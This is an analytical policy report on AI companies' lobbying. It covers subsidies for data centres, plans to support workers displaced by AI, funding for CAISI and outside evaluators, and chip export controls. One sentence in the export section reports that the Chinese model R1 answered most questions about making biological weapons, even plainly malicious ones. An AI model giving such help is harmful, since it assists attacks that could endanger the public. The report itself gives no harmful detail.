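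The economic version of this objection is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would cover that with about ten hours of revenue at its 2026 rate, while a company with sales of $200 million would spend a quarter of its revenue. The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies, as Anthropic's June framework did. That answers most of the objection, but it works less well with the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers. As training gets cheaper, a small model could cross a threshold meant for large ones. A legislator could exempt its developer and leave a dangerous model untested, or require the developer to comply and impose the cost Sacks objects to. Public funding for the tests would make that choice easier.

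Other critics think the warnings are advertising. Anthropic published the first essay six weeks before it filed to go public, and calling its product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Hot Air argues that Anthropic would also gain from the rules, because the evaluators Amodei favours have financial and personal ties to his company and its movement. Alberto replies that Amodei was asking for regulation long before he could impose it, and that having investors to satisfy does not make him dishonest. The timing of the second essay also counts against the marketing theory, since Anthropic had already sold its shares. It still had a share price to protect, but news of a delayed model was unlikely to help with that. The concern about evaluators is more practical, and the state-run fund that Anthropic proposed to California would partly address it.

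Some critics object that the proposals are too weak. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, and doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. Amodei answers that authoritarian states would build it first if democracies stopped, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would persuade him, and under present law the decision to stop would be Anthropic's.

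## Public money for data centres, energy and displaced workers

The developers that called for slower AI progress in September 2026 had also been asking governments to help them build faster through tax credits, quicker permits and more electricity. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added plans to support people who lose work to AI. These plans could cost taxpayers far more than the earlier requests if the companies' own forecasts come true.

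### The backstop episode

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House sought relief from state laws and asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted the phrase in a letter to Altman. On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) made the request more specific. He asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres. The tax credit covers 35 per cent of the cost of building chip factories. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of scarce supplies such as transformers and electrical steel.

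On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further at a Wall Street Journal event. According to Tom's Hardware, she said OpenAI was looking for banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" help to finance its chips, and she mentioned a guarantee. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

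David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. According to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, he added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. Altman then posted that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Business Day (2025) reported that he repeated the request for the tax credit a day later. According to PYMNTS, he called support for a domestic supply chain "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI.

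Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane sought guarantees only for manufacturers, but not with Friar's first answer. He also did not withdraw the request for a data centre tax credit. In November, Warren told the White House that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act to support its data centres (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). This overstated the letter's request, because Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers and raw materials. But Warren was right that Altman had ruled out help for OpenAI's own data centres but not guarantees for the industry, which would also benefit OpenAI. Sacks had not answered her by late January.

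A loan guarantee makes borrowing cheaper because the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for a year to buy chips, and lenders can earn 4 per cent on safe government bonds. The company has a 10 per cent chance of failing, in which case the lender recovers only $5 billion by selling the chips. To earn 4 per cent on average, the lender has to charge 10 per cent, or $1 billion. With a guarantee it can charge 4 per cent, or $400 million, so the company saves $600 million if it survives.

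If the company fails, the government pays the lender $10.4 billion, sells the chips for $5 billion and loses $5.4 billion. A 10 per cent chance of that loss costs taxpayers $540 million on average, which is also the company's average saving (a 90 per cent chance of saving $600 million). The guarantee moves the risk from the lender to taxpayers without reducing it. The government could break even on average by charging the company $600 million when it repays the loan, but then the company would gain nothing. A subsidised guarantee makes sense only if private lenders overestimate the risk or the project brings public benefits that its owner can't charge for.

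A tax credit costs taxpayers money even when the company succeeds. If the wider credit covered the same $10 billion of chips, it would cost $3.5 billion, more than six times the average cost of the guarantee. The credit Altman kept asking for could therefore easily cost more than the guarantee he had rejected, even though the guarantee sounded worse. OpenAI was planning over $400 billion of investment in its Stargate data centres over three years. A 35 per cent credit on $400 billion would be $140 billion, though the actual cost would be lower because some spending would not qualify. Partners that borrow and build for OpenAI might claim much of the credit, and OpenAI would benefit through lower prices.

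The remark caused alarm partly because OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. Warren calculated that OpenAI could fall $300 billion short even if its sales met its forecasts. She left out the $90 billion it expected to take in during 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap. But she also assumed that all its later revenue could go towards these commitments, with nothing spent on staff or other costs.

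### Electricity, permits and land

Most of Lehane's October letter was about electricity. He wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024, and cited China's 429 gigawatts as the reason. Under his proposals, the federal government would lend money for power lines and gain more authority to approve them over state objections. Agencies would speed up environmental reviews for data centres on federal land or with federal funding, set uniform rules for backup generators and shorten the process for water permits. OpenAI had already endorsed the SPEED Act, a bill that would do part of this by reducing delays under the main federal law on environmental reviews.

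Lehane also wanted data centres to get earlier grid connections if they agreed to use less power during shortages. Suppose a regional grid can supply 50 gigawatts and demand reaches 49 on a few summer afternoons. A data centre that always draws 2 gigawatts would overload the grid on those afternoons, but one that drops to 1 gigawatt would not. The grid company could connect the flexible data centre without waiting years for new lines. The owner would lose some computing time or run its own generators, which is one reason the rules on generators matter.

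The administration was already doing some of this. By the time Lehane wrote, the Energy Department had asked the federal energy regulator to set standard rules for connecting large users, and had exempted very small reactors on federal sites from fuller environmental review. Officials had also announced plans to revise the clean air rules on when construction may begin. OpenAI's requests for quicker permits were easier to grant than its request for a wider tax credit, which needed approval from Congress and would have added to the deficit. But shorter reviews give neighbours less time to find problems with water or air pollution.

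Anthropic asks for faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power and for long-distance transmission lines in *Policy*, a summary of its positions. It has also promised to pay for the transmission lines and substations its own data centres need, and for any rise in electricity prices they cause. It thinks the whole industry should do the same. The promise could save households a lot of money. If a utility spent $500 million on a line for one data centre and spread the cost over a million households, each would pay $500. The part about prices is harder to check because it requires an estimate of what electricity would have cost without the data centre.

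OpenAI likewise wrote in April 2026 that data centres should "pay their own way". *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) argues that the public needs figures on each site's energy use to judge such promises, and that other developers have resisted providing them. It cites an investigation which found that Microsoft and the trade group DIGITALEUROPE had won a clause in EU law that keeps data on individual data centres confidential. The clause differed from the industry's wording by only a few words. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google left energy reporting forms blank or supplied no data. Microsoft's electricity use nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 29.8 million megawatt-hours. OpenAI was not responsible for Microsoft's lobbying, but Nemitz found nothing about compulsory disclosure in OpenAI's paper.

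Local opposition made the subject more urgent by the midterms. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer agreements to communities near its projects and to propose state laws giving residents a say in how projects are built and what benefits they receive, which is not the same as a right to refuse a project. OpenAI also wanted people to call data centres "AI compute campuses". Lehane publicly described the debate over data centres as "democracy in action". In a private note to about six possible presidential candidates, reported by Politico and retold in DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, he warned that Democrats who opposed data centres could end up on the wrong side of the debate. He wrote that if the country lost its AI lead to China, their opposition could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for the Iraq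 war.

Governments also support developers by buying from them. In May 2026 Lehane told Axios (2026) that AI companies need contracts and light regulation while the government needs their systems, and that a new kind of public-private body might have to manage the relationship. OpenAI's October letter had made federal use of AI one of its four main recommendations. Anthropic, which has provided Claude to all three branches of the US government, argues that democracies must adopt AI faster than authoritarian states. Both companies sell AI, so their advice to use more of it also promotes their products. But dependence on a customer does not always decide a company's position. Anthropic put its $200 million Pentagon contract at risk over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

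### OpenAI's plans for sharing the gains

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on what governments could do if machines take over much of the work people are now paid for. More income would then go to the owners of capital, whom the United States taxes more lightly, so the government would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on capital gains.

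In a 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested that policymakers "could" raise taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and look into taxes on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). The passage does not specify tax rates. In the same paper, OpenAI also proposed trials of a 32-hour working week and benefits that would expand automatically in a downturn, The Next Web (2026) reported.

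Its most ambitious idea was a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and give every citizen a share of the returns. OpenAI wanted AI companies to contribute to the fund, but left the amount for them and policymakers to agree on. One per cent of Anthropic, at its stock market value of about $2 trillion, would be worth $20 billion, or roughly $60 per American. Companies would have to contribute far larger stakes before the fund could replace anyone's wages.

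Lehane compared sharing AI wealth to the way Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. The comparison is incomplete because Alaska collects that money by law and does not depend on oil companies agreeing to give it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something closer to Alaska's approach. According to LPE Project, his plan would use the government's taxing power to take part-ownership of the largest AI companies and guarantee a public fund seats on their boards.

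A wealth fund could also weaken public support for regulating AI. Salvaggio objected that it would in effect put every citizen into a mutual fund for generative AI and tie social programmes to the industry's success. A retired person whose yearly dividend depended on AI profits might hesitate to support a law that delayed new models. A fund that invested across the whole economy would reduce this problem. OpenAI did want the fund to invest in firms outside the AI industry, though mainly ones that use AI.

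OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that accompanies the paper. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund.

Lehane returned to the subject on 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Qazinform's *The AI debate is about to change*, his essay "2028: The AI Election" cited a poll in which 84 per cent of voters expected AI to benefit the richest 1 per cent, while 41 per cent thought people like them would gain financially within five years. Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* describes economic proposals from Lehane that are milder than those of April: tax incentives for workers who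 learn AI skills, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing.

The Treasury would pay for the tax incentives, and some of the money would probably go towards AI products. According to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center*, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Lehane would not oblige companies to share their gains with workers or to pay for the jobs they replace. She suggested changes to corporate tax, which OpenAI had raised in April, and incentives to keep human workers, which Anthropic had proposed in June.

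### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) bases its proposals on the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, the government would prepare by extending the investment accounts it now opens for newborn children to all working-age adults, and by giving tax credits to companies that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. It would also offer wage insurance. If the insurance covered half of any loss in salary, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes can pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but adds that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

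If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, unemployment insurance would automatically last longer in every state, and people who had used it up would get monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that limit how quickly firms replace workers, as long as the rules applied to everyone. Such rules would reduce Anthropic's sales, since many of the firms replacing workers would be its customers.

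If unemployment rose above any historical peak, the government would need to support much of the workforce for years. Anthropic lists ways the government could raise the money, including higher capital gains taxes, a consumption tax and a levy on AI use, and ways to spend it, such as a basic income. But it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this case. The framework does not name a bill.

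The unemployment rate is a familiar trigger, but it can fall without anyone finding a job. If 10 people in a workforce of 100 are looking for jobs, the rate is 10 per cent. If five of them give up, official statistics no longer count them as part of the workforce, and the rate drops to 5 out of 95, or 5.3 per cent, which is almost down to Anthropic's lowest level. Anthropic knows that the rate can mislead and wants governments to watch wages and the number of people in work or looking for it, but it doesn't specify how those figures would change the response.

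The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that taxing AI use to slow its adoption conflicts with taxing it to raise revenue. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and the government adds a 10 per cent tax. If spending before tax falls to $95 billion, the tax raises $9.5 billion but barely slows adoption. If spending falls to $40 billion, the tax slows adoption a great deal but raises only $4 billion. A government could not rely on the same tax both to protect jobs when unemployment reaches 10 per cent and to pay for a basic income later.

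The framework is also unclear about who would pay for the investment accounts. Anthropic wants people to be able to use them to hold shares in AI companies, which the current accounts do not allow. AI companies would give up part of their value if they donated the shares, but Anthropic and its competitors would gain new investors if the government or the account holders bought them. Anthropic went public five months after it made the proposal, so the difference matters to its shareholders.

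Alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for research and trials of public policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The total equals about three days of the company's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It is too small to fund large-scale support for displaced workers. The American workforce is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 per cent would put another 8.5 million out of work. If each drew $400 a week, the extra benefits would cost $3.4 billion a week, and $350 million would cover less than a day. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of the larger bill but has not proposed a figure.

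| Plan | Who would pay | How much | Bill backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Taxpayers | 35% of qualifying costs, plus loans and grants | SPEED Act, on environmental reviews |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Owners of capital, and AI companies by agreement | No tax rates; research grants of up to $100,000 | None known |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government, perhaps later through new taxes | No total; $350 million from Anthropic for research and fellowships | None named |
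| Lehane, November 2026 | Mainly the Treasury, through tax incentives | No total reported | None known |

### Whether the economic plans are marketing

Salvaggio calls OpenAI's April paper a "policymercial", an advertisement written as policy. In one section, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies by using AI for routine tasks, but doesn't specify what the government should do. In another, on a "Right to AI", it treats access to AI models like access to electricity and suggests subsidies. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* describes the paper as seemingly designed to appeal to Democrats, who had a chance of sweeping the midterms. Nemitz says the proposed wealth fund and shorter working week would be voluntary, unlike the labour laws of the New Deal, which OpenAI invokes.

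OpenAI's earlier lobbying supports the critics, because it shows that the company evidently knows how to write a request that an official can act on. When Lehane wanted help with data centres, he named the tax credit, the federal loan programmes, the regulator's order and the bill, but the company offered a list of possibilities when it discussed taxes on its own shareholders.

The best defence of these proposals is that some would cost the companies money and that few others were proposing anything as broad. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* accepts that self-interest shapes such papers but finds OpenAI's more comprehensive than anything governments had produced. The blogger fasterplease, in *OpenAI*, grants that the paper serves public relations but credits it with showing that society can choose how AI changes the economy. Calvin, a frequent critic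 of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that some of its concrete suggestions were good, though he meant those on audits and incident reports. He hoped the company would stop attacking politicians who supported the same policies. Critics can also hold a company to a published position. A senator could, for example, cite OpenAI's April paper if the company lobbied against a higher capital gains tax.

Both companies want benefits to rise automatically when conditions worsen, but neither has proposed a similar trigger for the taxes that would fund its plans. Congress could, for example, pass a law now that raises the top capital gains rate by a set amount if wages fall below a set share of national income. The companies could reasonably object to fixing tax rates now for an economy that may never arrive, but under this law nobody would pay more unless the wage share fell that far.

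## Public funding for safety testing, research and resilience

Developers have asked for far less public money to test AI for danger than to build it. In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress to increase funding for AI work at NIST, the federal measurement agency, by $15 million over that year's level. It also asked for 22 more staff, which would have doubled the number of people working on the agency's AI programmes.

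Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) used budget figures to make a good case that NIST was short of money. Congress had last met the agency's AI funding request in full in the 2020 budget. The increase NIST requested had since shrunk from $25 million for 2021 to $5 million for 2024. Anthropic therefore wanted to triple that 2024 increase. NIST could use the money to check whether existing tests of language models were scientifically valid, and to build a voluntary testbed like the one it ran for face recognition software.

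In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the idea "doesn't require anything too wild". It would have placed no obligation on Anthropic, since developers could have ignored the testbed. But the money would have been useful whatever rules came later, because regulators cannot enforce a safety test until someone has designed it.

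The government set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST soon afterwards, but no statute established it, so a new administration could close it. In October 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that signed a letter asking Congress to establish the institute in law by the end of the year, but Congress did not do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the letter's organisers, then used its *Policy Recommendations* to urge the incoming Congress to fund NIST's full request of $47.7 million for AI work in 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve the institute, according to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025). The institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and still has no statute of its own.

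### Requests without amounts

By 2026 the companies wanted a much stronger CAISI but no longer proposed a budget for it. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to give CAISI "sufficient funding" to test frontier models, write standards and certify outside assessors. It also wanted CAISI to have access to classified computers and to be able to hire quickly at competitive salaries, under rules like those for the government's chip subsidy programme. Under the proposal, CAISI would also give grants to new organisations that assess AI.

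OpenAI said it was offering principles and leaving the details for later, which is reasonable for a new institution. But when it wanted a tax credit for data centres, it named a rate of 35 per cent. Legislators were also ready to discuss figures. Two days after the blueprint came out, the draft Great American AI Act proposed $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

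Anthropic's June framework doesn't include a budget for CAISI either. Yet Anthropic would ideally like a government agency that could do everything the company asks of independent evaluators: test models, examine safeguards and judge the overall risk. The agency might eventually replace the private evaluators. This would require many more government experts than OpenAI's plan, in which certified outsiders would do part of the work.

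The second half of the framework is about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Against biological threats, Anthropic wants governments to pay for:

- surveillance systems that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen early;
- laboratories and forensic teams that can trace an outbreak to its source;
- stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers;
- better protection against airborne infection in hospitals, schools and public utilities;
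- research on antivirals that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

For defense against cyberattacks, it proposes spending public money to secure old and open-source software, and to send engineers to water utilities, small hospitals and other operators that can't afford their own. The government would also keep a reserve of equipment for electricity and water systems, because replacements can take a long time to arrive. Other proposals are mainly rules, such as a requirement to screen orders for synthetic genes, and would cost companies more than the government.

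Anthropic's framework doesn't give a price for any of its spending items, so legislators can't tell how ambitious the plan is. If a reusable respirator cost $40, a stockpile for 5 million workers would cost $200 million and one for 50 million would cost $2 billion, and the framework is consistent with either. Its one measure of scale is for software security, where it calls for the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, and to deal with each within a week.

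The administration, by contrast, proposed cutting $707 million from that agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in its 2027 budget. MeriTalk reported that the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. Congress usually changes presidents' budgets a great deal, but a company that wanted the agency to do at least ten times as much had a clear reason to oppose the cut.

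Some of the resilience money would also go to the AI industry. Anthropic wants governments to fund partnerships between AI developers and biodefence researchers, while OpenAI wants investment in "AI-enabled" defences. Such tools may well be the best way to find software flaws or design drugs quickly, but the two companies sell them, and neither plan asks developers to help pay for resilience.

There is little sign that the companies pressed hard for any of this funding. Public First Action, an advocacy organisation that Anthropic funds, does not include money for testing or resilience among its four stated priorities, which are transparency, federal rules that don't override stronger state ones, chip export controls, and regulation of biological and cyber risks.

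### What CAISI and its British counterpart receive

Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The money came out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. CAISI had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, during which the models it tests became far more capable.

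Gates and Szakal told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* (2026) that the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027. They put the current budget at $11 million, slightly above the congressional figure. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI would grow while NIST, whose measurement experts it may need, shrank. The increase is still only a request, and Congress has been funding the government through a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

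Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. He thinks the centre needs about $100 million and proposed that amount in committee, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much work CAISI would have. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed with him at a July hearing that CAISI could use more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Kratsios's main concern was recruitment, since people who can test frontier models earn much more in industry.

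The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If CAISI receives $10 million a year, the British institute receives a little under $60 million. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

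Money explains only part of the difference. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. OpenAI's plan depends on developers having to disclose CAISI's findings and defend their response. A larger budget would not help with that if officials kept the findings secret.

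The spending threshold in Anthropic's framework, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, offers a way to compare CAISI with a developer. A company right at that limit would have a research budget 100 times CAISI's:

$1,000 million ÷ $10 million = 100

With the $28 million the administration has requested, the ratio would fall to about 36. The largest developers probably spend many times more than $1 billion. At its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic takes in revenue equal to CAISI's annual budget in about two hours. CAISI does not need to match a developer's spending, because testing a model costs much less than training one. But it has to examine several developers' models at once and compete with all of them for staff.

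### Developers' own grants

Developers have funded some outside safety research themselves. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced a fund of more than $10 million through their Frontier Model Forum. That December, OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Each programme was about the size of CAISI's annual budget, but company grants are harder to plan around than a yearly government appropriation because the company can end them at any time.

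Anthropic could soon give away much more. On 18 October 2026 it said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At a stock market value of about $2 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion, or 10,000 times CAISI's budget. The company mentioned donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. It has not set aside any of the fund for safety research or explained who will control it.

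Independent evaluators can also raise money elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, though METR may spend it over several years.

### Three ways to pay an evaluator

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay its evaluator, as companies do with financial auditors. This requires no new institution or public funding. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If its only income is $3 million a year from each of four developers, one harsh report could cost it a quarter of that income.

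In the second arrangement, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. This removes the pressure only if someone other than the developers also assigns the evaluators. If each developer could still pick its own, the harsh evaluator would lose the same $3 million, whereas it would lose nothing if an agency assigned the work. Evaluators paid from a fund could still depend on the industry as a whole, especially if the companies controlled the fund, as they might under Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator.

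The third source is public money, which could fund evaluators through grants or pay an agency's own staff. Evaluators would then have no reason to please developers, but would depend on whoever sets the budget. CAISI faces this danger because the White House could replace its head and stop its reports.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as payment, so even one funded entirely by donors can be unable to work if a developer refuses to work with it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reports that companies have given METR access to unreleased information and free computing credits. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the companies would keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic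 releases* (2026).

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. One of these was SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR, at the highest level, can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

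The companies' documents support different arrangements, and Anthropic has backed all three.

| Document | Who would pay the evaluators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Developers would hire their auditors; CAISI could give grants to assessment organisations |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The government or a pooled fund |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | Developers could pay, if the payment did not depend on the result |
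| Anthropic's submission to California, October 2026 | A pooled fund run by the state |
| White House commitments, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk | Each company would hire its own auditor |

The two October documents are the hardest to reconcile. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, Anthropic wanted California's fund to replace direct payments from the companies under review. Anthropic's federal bill would have allowed those payments, and it might have prevented California from setting up the fund because it would have overridden state rules on audits.

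Newsom's advisers recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. They also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. A 10 per cent surcharge, for example, would add $500,000 to the price of a $5 million audit. This would give developers who can choose their own auditors another reason to buy a cheaper, less thorough audit. A flat charge on each large developer would avoid this problem.

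### Who should bear the cost

The main argument against public funding is that safety testing is part of the cost of making a dangerous product. If taxpayers cover it, the developer's product looks cheaper than it is. Developers can afford to pay for the testing. The $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs is about 0.23 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, and Anthropic would share that cost with several other companies.

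Those who favour public funding reply that an evaluator paid by developers will end up serving them. This objection is strong against direct payment but weak against a compulsory charge, because a developer could not punish a harsh report by withholding money if the law fixed the charge and an agency chose the evaluators. California's Legislative Analyst's Office examined a similar proposed state measure, under which officials would certify evaluators and review plans to expand AI capabilities. The office expected the work to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally paid from fees, assessments and penalties. Either programme could cost more than CAISI receives from Congress while drawing little on general taxation.

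A charge on developers has the same weakness as Google's plan, because a few large companies would supply most of the agency's income. Some public money would make the agency less dependent on any one company. It could also pay for work that no developer has a reason to fund, such as CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

The case for public money is stronger for resilience. Disease surveillance and respirators protect people from both natural and engineered epidemics, including attacks made with foreign models or models whose weights anyone can download. No government could bill every developer responsible. But Anthropic argues for acting now partly on the grounds that AI is making attacks easier, and a developer that adds to the danger has a weaker case for leaving the whole cost of defence to taxpayers.

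## Chip exports, competition with China and international agreements

American safety laws have little effect on models that Chinese companies build and release in China. Some developers conclude that the United States should regulate its own companies lightly so that they stay ahead. Others want it to deny China the chips needed to train and run AI, and OpenAI has argued for both.

### The submissions of March 2025

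The Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Much of what the companies wrote about exports concerned the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, most countries faced caps on imports, and China and a few others could not buy the chips at all.

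Writing for OpenAI, Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but opening the top one to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and was unlikely to let chips reach China. He wanted to abolish the caps on computing power in top-tier countries and seek a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips. He suggested widening the controls on China to cover chips for running models at scale as well as for training them. He also proposed that data centres in top-tier countries should not use Chinese models that created privacy and security risks, which many readers thought was aimed at DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek's free models competed with OpenAI's paid ones, so the ban would have helped OpenAI commercially whether or not it improved security.

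Anthropic (2025) wanted tighter controls, beginning with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power to generate a model's many attempts at a problem and then strengthens whatever worked.

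Anthropic also worried about smuggling. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and the order did not count towards any cap. A smuggler with 30 front companies could order 1,699 chips through each, or 50,970 in total, without any review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit and more money for export enforcement. It also wanted high-risk countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

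Google asked for "balanced" export controls, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). It accepted the diffusion rule's security aims but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", Fortune reported. Microsoft also took a softer position on chip exports than Anthropic, according to Semafor. Both Google and Microsoft rent out computing power abroad, so the rule's caps limited what they could build and sell there. But Microsoft had itself suggested export conditions for data centres in its 2023 licensing plan. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

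Meta focused mainly on open models. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the company called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and argued that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Meta (2024) had made a similar case to the Commerce Department a year earlier, and Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, had offered the company's Llama models to American national security agencies. Open weights spread American technology, but Meta cannot choose who receives them. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

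Lehane and Meta also cited competition with China in the copyright debate. Both wanted the law to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, which needs no permission or payment, and Meta wanted Trump to declare this on his own authority. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument supports access to the works, but doesn't require it to be free. If Congress let developers train on any published work for a fixed fee, American models could learn from the same material as Chinese ones. The fee would raise costs, though, and small developers would find it hardest to pay.

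| Company | What it wanted at home | What it wanted for exports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; fair use for training | More countries in the top tier, without caps; a ban on Huawei chips; wider controls on China |
| Anthropic | Government testing of models; faster permits for power and data centres | Controls on the H20 and some model weights; fewer orders without review; more enforcement |
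| Google | Preemption of state AI laws | Lighter burdens on cloud companies |
| Meta | A declaration that training is fair use | No controls on open models |

Anthropic also cited competition with China when asking for government help, including 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. But it argued for more oversight too, saying the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. One reason it gave was that the Chinese model R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. It added that developers should have to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to exempt companies from state safety laws.

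### Nvidia, the H200 and Congress

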